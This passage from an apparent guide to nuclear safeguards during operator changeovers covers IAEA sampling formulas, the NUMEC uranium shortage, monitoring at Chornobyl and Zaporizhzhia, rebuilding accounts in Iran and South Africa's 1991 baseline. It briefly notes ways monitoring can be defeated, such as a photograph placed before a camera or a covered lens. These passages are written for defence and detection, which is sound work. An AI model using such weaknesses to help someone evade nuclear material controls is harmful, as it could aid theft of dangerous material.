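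As with a material balance, the parties compare the difference with the measurement error. They should also add up the differences over time, because a thief can take a little from each shipment. If ten shipments each arrive 0.4 kg short, each shortage may be small enough to ignore, but together they come to 4 kg. If the differences came only from random error, all ten would be in the same direction only about once in 500 times. A wrongly calibrated scale would produce the same pattern, so the parties should test both scales before they accuse anyone.

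The outgoing operator should not close its measurement laboratory until the last shipment has arrived and both operators have resolved any differences between their measurements. Once the laboratory closes, the new operator may have nobody to ask how the outgoing operator took its measurements.

### How many containers to measure

The material balance is only as accurate as the figure for closing stock. If the team copies the uranium weights from the can labels, it will count a mislabelled can of sand as uranium. Someone has to measure the contents, but measuring every can may take too long.

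The IAEA uses a simple rule to choose the number of containers:

**n = N(1 − β^(1/r))**

Here, N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and r is the number of containers that must be missing or empty to make up the quantity of concern. The result, n, is the number of containers to measure, rounded up.

Suppose a store has 200 cans, each of which should contain 2.5 kg of uranium-235. The quantity of concern is 25 kg, so a thief would have to empty 10 cans. The parties accept a 5 per cent chance of missing such a theft. The required sample is 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or 51.8, so they measure 52 cans.

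The rule works because each emptied can has a 148 in 200 chance, or 74 per cent, of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is roughly 0.74 to the tenth power, which is just under 5 per cent. This is approximate because each can the team draws slightly changes the odds for the rest. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact method gives the same number or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. In this example it gives 51.

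The thief could also take a smaller amount from more cans. The team would then need to measure fewer cans, but more precisely. The table applies the same rule to three ways of stealing 25 kg.

| Cans affected | Taken from each | Cans to measure | What the measurement has to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 kg | 52 | The uranium is gone |
| 20 | 1.25 kg | 28 | Half the uranium is gone |
| 200 | 0.125 kg | 3 | 5 per cent of the uranium is gone |

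A team can combine these checks. It might test 52 cans with a radiation detector, measure 28 of them more carefully and send material from three to a laboratory. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes a method for planning such a series, in which the more sensitive measurements cover fewer items. The numbers in the table assume that each measurement always detects a bad can. If a measurement can miss one, the team has to measure more cans.

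The 5 per cent figure applies only to a theft of 25 kg. If someone had emptied a single can, a sample of 52 cans would include it only 26 per cent of the time.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The smallpox vials were present but missing from the records. At the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania, the records listed uranium that nobody could find.

NUMEC started in 1957 and made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium, much of which belonged to the US government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, reviewed the plant's accounts and estimated that the plant had lost about 178 kg since it opened. Known causes such as waste could explain all but about 94 kg. Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, bought NUMEC in 1967, and Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of reactor equipment, took it over in 1971.

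The AEC could not rule out theft, but it thought poor accounting was the most likely explanation. On this view, NUMEC had repeatedly underestimated how much uranium it lost during processing and had covered the shortage on each finished job with material from the next. Later experience at the plant gives this some support. When another shortage appeared in the 1970s, under Babcock & Wilcox, investigators traced more than half of it to previously unrecorded losses. Uranium had collected on workers' clothes and in floors, air-cleaning equipment and machinery.

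Several Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officials believed instead that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties to Israel, and Israeli intelligence officers visited the plant in 1968. Former US officials said agents had also found traces of apparently American highly enriched uranium near Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. Shapiro denied any diversion. The FBI investigated him for years, but prosecutors never charged anyone. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the case in 1978 and could not determine what had happened. It criticised the agencies for failing to investigate together and in time.

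The evidence for diversion is circumstantial. The 1968 visit came after the AEC had found the shortage, so it cannot show how that uranium disappeared. Traces near Dimona would be stronger evidence, but they would still have to be linked to Apollo. The accounting explanation is also incomplete, because later hidden losses do not show where the earlier 94 kg went, though both explanations could be partly true.

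NUMEC paid the government for the missing uranium, which settled the debt but did not help anyone find the material. It had allegedly covered each job's losses with uranium from the next, so that each job's closing stock was false and the shortage grew until an outside inspector looked at the whole account. An incoming operator should therefore ask for every material balance since the plant opened or was last thoroughly cleaned out, and add up the differences. If possible, the outgoing operator should clean out the equipment before the joint inventory, so that the parties can weigh what has collected inside.

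### A full count or a sample

A full count is the better choice when a single item could do serious harm. If the quantity of concern is one vial, r is 1 in the sampling rule, and the team must check 95 per cent of the vials to keep the chance of a miss at 5 per cent, so it may as well check them all. A full count is also better for radioactive sources, which are usually few and carry serial numbers.

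Counting is much faster than measuring, however. The team can count 200 cans in an hour or two. If measuring one can takes half an hour, measuring all of them takes 100 hours, and measuring a sample of 52 takes 26. For most large stores, the parties should count and identify every item but measure only a sample. Measuring can also damage an item or put it at risk. For example, opening a vial of freeze-dried virus uses up some of the material and exposes whoever opens it.

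If even one sampled can has an unexplained shortage, the parties should measure the rest of that group. The sampling rule gives the number of cans to measure to detect a problem, but it does not estimate how much is missing.

Neither method covers a room that is not on the plan. No sample drawn from the list of registered pathogens at the NIH, however large, could have included the smallpox vials. The parties therefore have to search every room, freezer and cupboard for unlisted items, even if they measure only a few of the things they find. Searching for digital files is harder still, because copies may exist on machines that neither party knows about.

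### Accepting the stock as is or after a survey

A buyer can accept the stock "as is", as it can a contaminated site, and take over the seller's figures without checking them. This may be reasonable for a few sealed sources with good records and a recent inspection, but it is a poor choice for powders, old waste or unlabelled freezers, where a shortage is easy to miss. A lower price can compensate the buyer for clean-up costs, but it does not protect the public if uranium has been stolen.

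If the buyer accepts the stock only after a survey, the seller has a reason to help. The seller will make sure the person who kept the accounts is available if the sale cannot close until the parties have explained a 3 kg difference. The disadvantage is delay, which carries the same risks as waiting for a regulator's consent.

In an emergency, the incoming operator should take custody immediately but wait to accept the seller's inventory figures until it has checked them. On the first day it can guard the site, count the containers, seal everything it has not measured and record the seller's figures as unverified. The contract should give it a fixed period to measure the stock and dispute those figures, and should keep the seller's records staff available until that period ends. The drug rule already separates custody from accuracy in this way, since the buyer keeps the old records while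 the seller remains responsible for their accuracy. That responsibility protects the buyer much less if the seller no longer exists, so a buyer who expects the seller to dissolve should insist on measuring the stock before the handover, or on having a third party hold money until the measurements are complete.

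## Keeping seals, cameras and data links working during the changeover

After the joint inventory, the incoming operator relies on seals, cameras and sensors until the next inventory. A changeover puts this equipment at risk because the contracts for electricity, data lines and maintenance may change on the same day as the guards.

### What each device needs to keep working

To attach a metal seal, an inspector threads a wire through a container's lid and body, closes the ends inside a numbered cap and writes down the number. The seal needs no electricity, but someone has to visit the container to check it, and a cut wire does not show when it was cut. An electronic seal uses a loop of optical fibre with light passing through it. If someone opens the loop, the light stops and the seal stores the time. It can send that record over a network, but it needs a battery.

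A surveillance camera takes pictures at set intervals, saves them in local storage and sends copies to a reviewer. It can add a digital signature, a code computed with a secret key, to each picture so that the reviewer can detect later changes. The interval has to be shorter than the shortest time in which someone could remove the item. If lifting a heavy cask out of a building takes an hour, a picture every ten minutes will show the work about six times, but a thief could take a vial from a freezer between two pictures.

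Unattended radiation monitors detect some of what cameras miss. A detector beside a doorway registers spent fuel (used reactor fuel, which is intensely radioactive) as it passes, even in the dark, but may not be able to identify which fuel assembly passed.

| Device | If the power fails | If the network fails | If the operator stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal seal | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stays in place, but inspectors may not be able to reach it |
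| Electronic seal | Works until its battery runs out | Stores each opening but cannot report it | The operator can break it, and inspectors may never recover the record |
| Camera | Works until its battery runs out, if there is light | Stores pictures until its memory is full | The operator can cover the lens or switch off the lights |
| Radiation monitor | Works until its battery runs out | Stores readings until its memory is full | The operator can disconnect it or refuse entry for repairs |
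| Visiting inspector | Can use portable instruments | Can carry the records out | Cannot enter |

### Lost transmission and lost recording

When a data link fails, the camera can keep taking and storing pictures, but there are none to recover if the camera itself fails. A reviewer in a distant office receives nothing in either case, and cannot tell which has failed until the link returns or someone collects the storage.

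A broken data link delays the evidence, but leaves a gap in monitoring only if the stored data are also lost. The delay matters because if someone removes material on the first day, nobody will see the pictures until the link is restored. The IAEA's glossary gives a time of one to three months for converting the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components, and weeks for converting pure compounds of highly enriched uranium. Two weeks without data is therefore more worrying at a store of such uranium than at a store of spent fuel.

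Storage can also run out during a long break. Some recorders then overwrite the oldest pictures, which loses the beginning of the break, and others stop recording, which loses the end. Once the pictures arrive, the reviewer should check that they are numbered without gaps, that their signatures are valid and that the clock is right. The reviewer also has to examine the scene in the pictures, because the signatures would still be valid if someone had placed a photograph in front of the lens.

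### Chornobyl, 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested this equipment at two nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) describes how the agency used its own cameras, seals and radiation monitors at Ukraine's 15 operational reactors and most of the Chornobyl site. The equipment could send data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and inspectors visited to do the checks it could not.

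Chornobyl has three shut-down reactors, the reactor destroyed in 1986 and two facilities for processing and storing spent fuel. Russian forces seized the site on 24 February 2022. The next day, Ukraine told the IAEA in a special report that it had "lost control over nuclear material" at the site. A state must submit a special report when an unusual event may have led to the loss of nuclear material or made its removal possible.

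In its report, Ukraine told the agency the date after which it could no longer take responsibility for the material. It did not claim that any material was missing. Any outgoing operator who loses a site by force should send such a notice at once.

The agency also stopped receiving data from its equipment at Chornobyl. By the time its inspectors returned on 26–27 April, about two months after the seizure, the Russian forces had left. The inspectors re-established continuity of knowledge over all the nuclear material, while technicians repaired the unattended monitors and restored transmission. The need for repairs suggests that some of the equipment had stopped recording as well as sending. If so, the inspectors could not have relied on stored data alone and would have had to verify material on site.

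The technicians also installed a satellite link so the agency would no longer depend entirely on local telephone companies. Ukraine's own nuclear regulator was slower to recover, and regained direct communication with the plant only on 19 May. On 20 May, mines and destroyed bridges were still keeping its inspectors away.

### The interrupted link at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, has six reactors, a shared store for fresh fuel and a large dry store for spent fuel. Russian forces took control of it on 4 March 2022, and Ukraine told the IAEA in a second special report, dated the same day, that it had lost control of the nuclear material there. Ukrainian staff kept running the plant under the occupation, and Ukraine's regulator kept sending the IAEA accounting reports on movements of the material.

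The IAEA lost its data link to Zaporizhzhia on 30 May. When the link came back on 12 June, the agency could review the pictures its cameras had stored during the 13 days. The link failed again on 25 June. The IAEA attributed the interruptions at the two sites to local mobile and landline providers, and recorded that some lasted several weeks.

Without local storage, the incident would have left the agency with a 13-day monitoring gap, and it might have had to verify the affected material again at a site its inspectors could not enter. The agency also needed help from the operators of its monitored sites, whom it described as highly responsive in helping it find faults remotely and get equipment working again. A hostile operator could have withheld that help and blamed the telephone company.

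A backup link helps only if it does not fail with the first one. One military order or one damaged cable route can cut off both a mobile connection and a landline. By September 2022 the IAEA had a satellite link at Chornobyl but had not been able to install one at Zaporizhzhia. Transmission later improved. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the IAEA received all the data its equipment in Ukraine collected between 31 May and 29 August 2025.

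### The checks that needed someone on site

The agency would have needed inspectors on site even with a perfect data link. After staff refuel a reactor, an inspector has to verify the fuel in the core before staff close the vessel. An inspector also has to verify spent fuel when staff move it into a shielded cask, because the cask may never be opened again. The agency seals the casks in the dry store but cannot read those seals remotely.

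The agency also verifies the whole inventory of each reactor about once a year and allows at most 14 months between checks. By mid-July 2022 these checks were overdue at two of the Zaporizhzhia reactors. Staff had refuelled both but left them open until inspectors could come. An IAEA mission reached the plant at the start of September, verified the two reactors and checked the cask seals.

Leaving the reactors open kept the fuel available for checking. If the staff had closed them, the inspectors would have had to ask for them to be reopened or accept less certain evidence. In an ordinary handover, the parties can agree on similar pauses in advance, for example by barring anyone from welding a container shut or sending waste away until both sides have seen what is inside.

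The agency found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material in Ukraine. It said it would still consider the missed deadlines when drawing its formal conclusions for the year.

### Two operators for one plant

In October 2022, Russia declared that it had annexed the region around Zaporizhzhia, and a new company under Rosatom, its state nuclear corporation, took over running the nuclear plant there. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that had run the plant, still claimed to be the lawful operator. In February 2024, the plant stopped admitting Energoatom's employees. This completed the change in day-to-day control, although Ukraine and most other governments do not accept the change as lawful.

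The exclusion also made it harder for inspectors to ask questions. Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows Russia's nuclear industry, summarised an IAEA report for 21 February to 1 June 2026. The IAEA wrote that security personnel sometimes made workers less willing to speak openly. It put the workforce at about 5,000, including 600 contractors and 90 to 100 people from Russian nuclear plants, and called the level fairly stable over two years. Russia's figures show a fall from 4,966 in February 2025 to 4,376 in May 2026, a 12 per cent loss in 15 months, which does not look very stable. The IAEA and Russian totals for 2026 agree if Russia's leaves out the contractors.

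Russia has since issued its own operating licences for the first two reactors. In June 2025 Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, began a two-week inspection of both reactors to decide whether to license them. It granted the licences in December 2025 and February 2026, the same months the Ukrainian licences were due to expire, according to www1.ru's *Rostekhnadzor inspected fresh nuclear fuel at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). The plant had told the IAEA team to expect conditions on cooling water and outside power, which the plant would have to meet before either reactor could leave cold shutdown.

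### The areas closed to inspectors

The IAEA has kept a team at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, but in the first half of 2026 the team still could not enter the western part of the turbine halls at any of the six reactors. Bellona writes that the refusals rested on an assessment by Russian security personnel. In its 2025 report, the IAEA objected that nobody had given it a sound safety or security reason. The plant had also kept the team out of one of the electrical switchyards and, since July 2024, the central warehouse. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deny IAEA access to newly built dam* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the team was waiting for permission to see a new dam in the cooling system.

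During the same summer the team could visit the reactor halls, the fresh fuel store and the dry store for spent fuel. Operators do not normally keep nuclear material in a turbine hall, so the closed areas probably hinder the agency's safety assessment more than its accounting for nuclear material. The team has seen armoured personnel carriers at the plant but no heavy weapons in the areas open to it, and it cannot rule out heavy weapons elsewhere.

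Late notice can also spoil evidence. According to Bellona, Russian representatives told the team in May 2026 that a drone carrying explosives had landed near a turbine hall two days earlier without exploding, and the team could not confirm it. Safeguards cameras monitor nuclear material, so they are little help in checking such a claim.

### How the IAEA deals with both sides

The IAEA treats Ukraine as the state responsible for Zaporizhzhia and applies safeguards there under its agreement with Ukraine. The agency's board has refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take ownership of the plant. IAEA reports cite a UN General Assembly resolution of October 2022 that declared Russia's annexation invalid, and in the 2025 report, footnotes cite the resolution where the Russian regulator and power grid are mentioned.

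In practice, the IAEA has to work with whoever controls access to the plant. Grossi, its director general, met Ukraine's president in Kyiv on 3 June 2025 and the head of Rosatom in Kaliningrad three days later. In Kaliningrad they discussed safety at the plant and how to rotate the IAEA team safely. The agency also negotiates local ceasefires with both governments so that crews can repair power lines.

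Ukraine wants the Zaporizhzhia plant back under its full control and its own regulator's licence. UA.News' *A transformer was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that 63 countries supported a resolution at the IAEA's 2026 General Conference calling for this and for the withdrawal of Russian personnel. Russia treats the plant as its own property, licenses it under Russian law and accuses Ukraine of attacking it. The head of Rosatom said in November 2026 that Ukrainian strikes had killed 14 plant workers since April, according to Vesti's *Гросси объяснил отказ МАГАТЭ обвинять ВСУ в ударах по Запорожской АЭС*. Arms Control Today's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* reports that Ukraine opposes both the US and the Russian proposals for the plant's future.

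Grossi declines to say which side is responsible for the strikes. Vesti, a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying that the agency must be able to verify events independently before it comments. Declining to assign blame protects the team's access to the plant, but it can frustrate governments that think the answer is obvious.

Working with the occupying operator may also make it look legitimate. Russia counted IAEA staff as participants in 31 of its regulator's 77 inspection activities in the period after 14 February 2026. www1.ru described one of these inspections, a check of fresh fuel, as supervised by IAEA experts. A reader could easily think the agency had approved the regulator's work, when its experts may only have been observing. Bellona, which Russia has banned as an "undesirable organization", accuses Moscow of pressing the agency to take its side. It also notes that since March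 2026 the agency's public updates have not explicitly called Zaporizhzhia a Ukrainian facility, although the formal report for that period does.

On balance, the agency is right to stay. If it left, it would lose its only independent witnesses at the plant, the people who check the cask seals, and the ability to repair its cameras, while Ukraine would gain no practical control. The agency can limit the political damage by keeping its legal position in every document, including public updates, and by stating whether its staff supervised an inspection or only watched it.

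An incoming operator in an ordinary commercial dispute can also keep security arrangements separate from the question of ownership. Suppose two companies both claim to own a store of radioactive sources and one of them holds the keys. An inspector can deal with that company about locks, alarms and access without accepting its claim. Both companies should receive copies of the records, and each document should state that it does not determine who owns the store.

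### Power cuts and fuel for the generators

The Zaporizhzhia plant had ten power lines connecting it to the grid before the invasion and now depends on one. On 25 November 2026 it lost all outside power for the 28th time during the war, according to an IAEA statement reproduced in Mediafax's *AIEA colaborează cu Rusia și Ucraina pentru un armistițiu* (2026). The first nine losses occurred over more than three years and the next 19 in less than 17 months, so a plan based on the early record would have badly underestimated how often the plant would lose power.

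During each power cut the plant runs on diesel generators, and its fuel is getting scarce. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* reports that the plant used its emergency generators for almost three weeks in August and September 2026. At the end of October the IAEA had heard of no new diesel deliveries since March. Since 25 September only four of the 20 generators have started automatically, and during a cut of more than 12 hours on 8 November the plant reduced the number running to two. Its managers say that the tanks feeding each generator are full.

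When an operator has to save diesel, cooling the nuclear fuel should come first, and staff may switch off a less important circuit that supplies the cameras and data links. Before a handover, the incoming operator should therefore find out which circuit supplies each monitoring device and what happens to the device when the main supply fails. The best way is to cut the power and the network, one at a time, with both parties present, and confirm that the devices keep recording and that the stored data arrive afterwards.

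### Who should own the equipment and hold the keys

An outgoing operator that owns the cameras may take them away, stop paying for repairs or keep the recordings. If the incoming operator replaces them all on the first morning, it will have no pictures from the hours it takes to switch. The IAEA avoids both problems by bringing its own equipment. When Rosatom took over from Energoatom, the agency's right to its data did not depend on either company.

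In a friendly sale, the incoming operator can buy the equipment and the past recordings before closing and take over the maintenance contract on the same day. If the parties distrust each other or the outgoing operator may soon disappear, a regulator or an independent monitoring firm should own the equipment. This costs more, and somebody has to guarantee the fees.

The keys need a separate decision. They include the physical keys to the recorder cabinets and the cryptographic keys that sign the pictures and, if the system encrypts them, decrypt them. Anyone with a camera's signing key could forge pictures that pass the signature check, so that key should stay inside the camera, and neither operator should have a copy. Both operators can safely have the key that checks signatures. They should keep the old one after the changeover because they may need to prove years later that a picture is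 genuine.

Each recorder cabinet is best fitted with two locks, one for each party, so that neither can open it alone. A regulator should hold a spare key in a sealed envelope in case one party leaves with its key.

When the parties replace a seal, they should attach the new one before they cut the old one, and both parties should sign a record of both seal numbers. The old and new camera systems should also run together for at least a few days, and someone should record any difference between their clocks. Otherwise a delivery that the old camera shows at 11:58 may appear on the new one at 12:04, and the parties may argue about whether there were two deliveries.

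### How long local storage should last

Local storage has to hold data until someone can collect it, which may take much longer than a typical network failure lasts. At Zaporizhzhia, 13 days of storage would have just covered the interruption that began on 30 May. It would not have been enough if the link had stayed down until inspectors arrived, about six months after the plant was seized. At Chornobyl, inspectors were away for about two months.

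A camera that takes a picture every five minutes takes 288 a day. At 200 kilobytes each, six months of pictures need only about 10 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary, inexpensive memory card.

Electricity is a much harder constraint. A camera that draws 5 watts uses 120 watt-hours a day, or about 22 kilowatt-hours in six months, which is about what 36 car batteries of 600 watt-hours each can hold. For long absences, the operator needs devices that use very little power, a separate supply such as solar panels, or metal seals.

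Two months of storage is probably enough for an agreed sale, because both parties have reasons to let a technician in. Six months is a better minimum for a site that may be seized or whose ownership is in dispute. Backup batteries should cover the longest power cut on record at the site, plus a margin in case a future one lasts longer.

### When a second system is worth its cost

Overlapping systems are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two cameras has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down during a changeover. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If both cameras also share a power supply that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2 per cent, mostly because of the shared supply.

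A third camera on the same supply would reduce the risk only to about 2 per cent. Moving one of the original two to a separate, equally reliable supply would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent. A buyer who can afford only one improvement should therefore look for whatever all the devices depend on, such as a power cable, a telephone exchange or a single technician who knows the password.

How much to spend on backup equipment also depends on how hard it would be to recheck the item. If a room holds 20 radioactive sources with serial numbers, two people can recount them in a few minutes after a camera fails, so a second camera adds little. A cask of spent fuel that nobody may ever open again justifies a seal, a camera and a radiation monitor, preferably with separate power supplies, because there may be no practical way to replace evidence lost in a failure.

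## Rebuilding a trustworthy account after a monitoring gap

Sometimes the backup equipment fails too, or the new operator finds on arrival that nobody has watched the site for months. If the operator can still recover stored pictures, as the IAEA did at Zaporizhzhia, it may not need to rebuild the account. Otherwise it has to do so in six steps: establish the last trusted state, work out what could have happened since, obtain a declaration, measure what it can reach, test the records against physical traces, and set a new baseline.

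Iran is the most serious current example of a long gap, though not of a handover, since the operator did not change.

### Fixing the last trusted state

The team first records what the last reliable evidence established, and on what date. For most of Iran's uranium, that date is 13 June 2025, when Israeli strikes began and inspectors stopped work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium that day. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, all as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. News reports rarely mention the remaining 834.4 kg, which was in other forms.

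The estimate combined Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and calculations from the plants' operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and calculated the other 8 kg, which would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, well below the IAEA's 25 kg threshold. Even so, anyone who draws up such a list should mark every figure as measured or calculated, because a later shortage in a calculated figure may only mean that the calculation was wrong.

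Assets at one site can have different dates of last inspection. The IAEA last had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes. A new enrichment plant at Isfahan has no such date. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, inspectors planned to visit the next day, and the bombing began that morning or soon after. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors who eventually count what is there will have no earlier figure to compare it with.

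### Working out what could have happened since

The team then estimates the most that could have changed during the gap. If a store of heavy casks went unwatched for a weekend while its only crane was out of order, the casks are probably still there, and the team can concentrate on smaller items. More could have changed during a longer gap. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month, and on 30 July 2025 it told Iran that verification was overdue. By November 2026 the gap there had lasted 17 months.

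Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but does not create it. The roughly 265 kg of uranium-235 in Iran's most enriched material must therefore still exist somewhere, whether in its original containers, in a new product, in waste or scattered by an explosion. If Iran later accounted for 200 kg of it, inspectors would know that roughly 65 kg remained unexplained.

Evidence from outside the site can narrow the possibilities further. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In June he had described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The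 Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Satellite pictures leave more room for doubt because they do not show what is inside a container. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 per cent enriched uranium. The trucks could have been taking uranium out, bringing repair crews in or reinforcing the entrance. Such pictures still help inspectors decide where to go first.

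### Obtaining a declaration before measuring

Before anyone starts measuring, the party that held the site should state in writing what it believes is there, what moved, what was destroyed and what it cannot reach. Otherwise, a dishonest operator can fit its story to the inspectors' results. A declaration also gives inspectors specific claims to test, such as "twelve containers are in the north tunnel", which is much easier to check than "the material is safe".

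In July 2025 the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the bombed plants. It wanted the report first so that the two sides could then discuss how to verify it. Iran agreed to provide the report under an arrangement signed in Cairo that September. After the IAEA's board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information about the stockpile, Iran formally ended the arrangement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*) without having delivered the report.

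A new operator in a commercial handover can ask for the same thing from the last manager, a bankruptcy trustee or the guards who stayed. It should insist on separate entries for "destroyed" and "under the rubble", because a claim of destruction needs evidence and material under rubble still needs guarding.

### Measuring what the team can reach and testing the records

The team should start with the material that is most dangerous and easiest to carry. It should photograph each area before moving anything, seal whatever it cannot measure that day, and keep separate lists of items it has measured, items it has only seen and areas it could not enter. For a large group of intact containers, it can use the same sampling rule as in a handover inventory.

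Measurements at one site do little to close a gap at another. Iran admitted IAEA inspectors to several undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but since February 2026 they have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. These visits keep Iran and the agency in contact and allow inspectors to account for the fuel at Bushehr, but they do not reduce the uncertainty about the highly enriched uranium at Isfahan.

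Next, the team compares the operator's accounts with evidence that would be hard to change at the same time. Someone who rewrites a production ledger may overlook the electricity bills, the delivery notes held by a supplier, or the dust in a ventilation duct. The best records for this purpose come from people who had no reason to think about the inventory.

### What a new baseline can answer

The last step is to sign a dated list that gives the uncertainty of every quantity and names every place the team could not enter. Future inventories can start from this list even if the parties never agree about the past.

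| Question | What a new baseline can establish |
|---|---|
| What is here now? | The quantity, within measurement error, in every place the team has searched |
| Is it the original material? | Often yes, if the serial numbers, enrichment and composition match the old records |
| How much left during the gap? | An estimate, if the old figure was reliable and the team has searched everywhere the material could be |
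| When did it leave, and who took it? | Nothing, without witnesses or records from the gap |
| Did anyone use the equipment? | Sometimes, from wear, power consumption or traces of material |
| Did anyone copy a design or a file? | Nothing, because the original stays in place |

Temporary removal of material is especially hard to detect. If someone borrowed a radioactive source for a week and returned it undamaged, the new inventory would show no discrepancy. If the operator has established only that nothing is missing, it should therefore not write "nothing happened" in the new baseline.

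### "Not verified" does not mean "missing"

An item that nobody has been able to look for is unverified, and it counts as missing only once a proper search has failed to find it. Nobody can calculate the material unaccounted for at the bombed Iranian sites until inspectors have taken a physical inventory. Murphy writes that the highly enriched uranium "remains unaccounted for", which is fair in the everyday sense because Iran has not said what happened to it, but nobody yet knows whether any is missing in the accounting sense.

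In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times. The agency would have to write the same sentence even if all 440.9 kg were lying untouched in a tunnel. Its inability to verify the material is not evidence for or against diversion.

A state chooses whether to admit inspectors, so a refusal can be evidence that it has diverted material. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion of diversion and expects a guilty state to refuse access 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the suspicion to about 70 per cent. If an innocent state that feared bombing would refuse 80 per cent of the time, the suspicion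 rises only to about 23 per cent. Anyone judging Iran's refusal therefore has to take its stated reasons seriously.

Some doubts also predate the gap. On 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. The board was concerned about undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Counting all the declared uranium would not resolve those concerns.

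### Why Iran refuses access

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable, "materially impracticable" and contrary to its essential security. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, including at nuclear sites. In September the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) that Iran considered it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under such conditions.

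Iran also suspects that inspections help its enemies. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that both rounds of attacks followed IAEA findings. In November 2026 the US State Department offered a reward of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

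Governments disagree about who has to act first to restore inspections in Iran. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, Iran, Russia and China argued that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented access. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and in September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

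Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. Grossi had told the board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but Iran evidently wants him to go further.

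Iran's fear of revealing where its uranium is seems reasonable, because a precise list of surviving containers would be very useful to anyone planning another strike. The danger to inspectors is a weaker reason for refusing access, since Iran admitted them to Bushehr in June 2026 after reporting four attacks on that site in March and April. Bushehr's location is already known, so an attacker would learn little from a visit there. This suggests that Iran could also reopen its undamaged sites at known locations without revealing much. Grossi has asked for "gradual measures" of roughly this kind, which would at least stop the monitoring gap from growing at those sites.

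### How inspectors rebuilt South Africa's account

South Africa faced a longer reconstruction and completed most of it. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material that October. Its pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989 without international inspection. The inspectors had no trusted baseline for the plant, so they had to reconstruct about 15 years of its operating history from the beginning.

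South Africa had melted its weapon material into ingots and presented them as its opening inventory. Inspectors could weigh and analyse every item on the country's list and still not know whether the list was complete. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalled in an oral history published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, that after Iraq and North Korea his colleagues no longer thought a correct list was enough.

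The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team worked. South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, but the team wanted more and obtained the accounting records, electricity data, a history of all movements of nuclear material, and the plant's own yearly figures for unexplained losses. The rules required operators to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The team checked them at random for consistency, then studied the periods when production had risen or fallen, because those changes needed an explanation.

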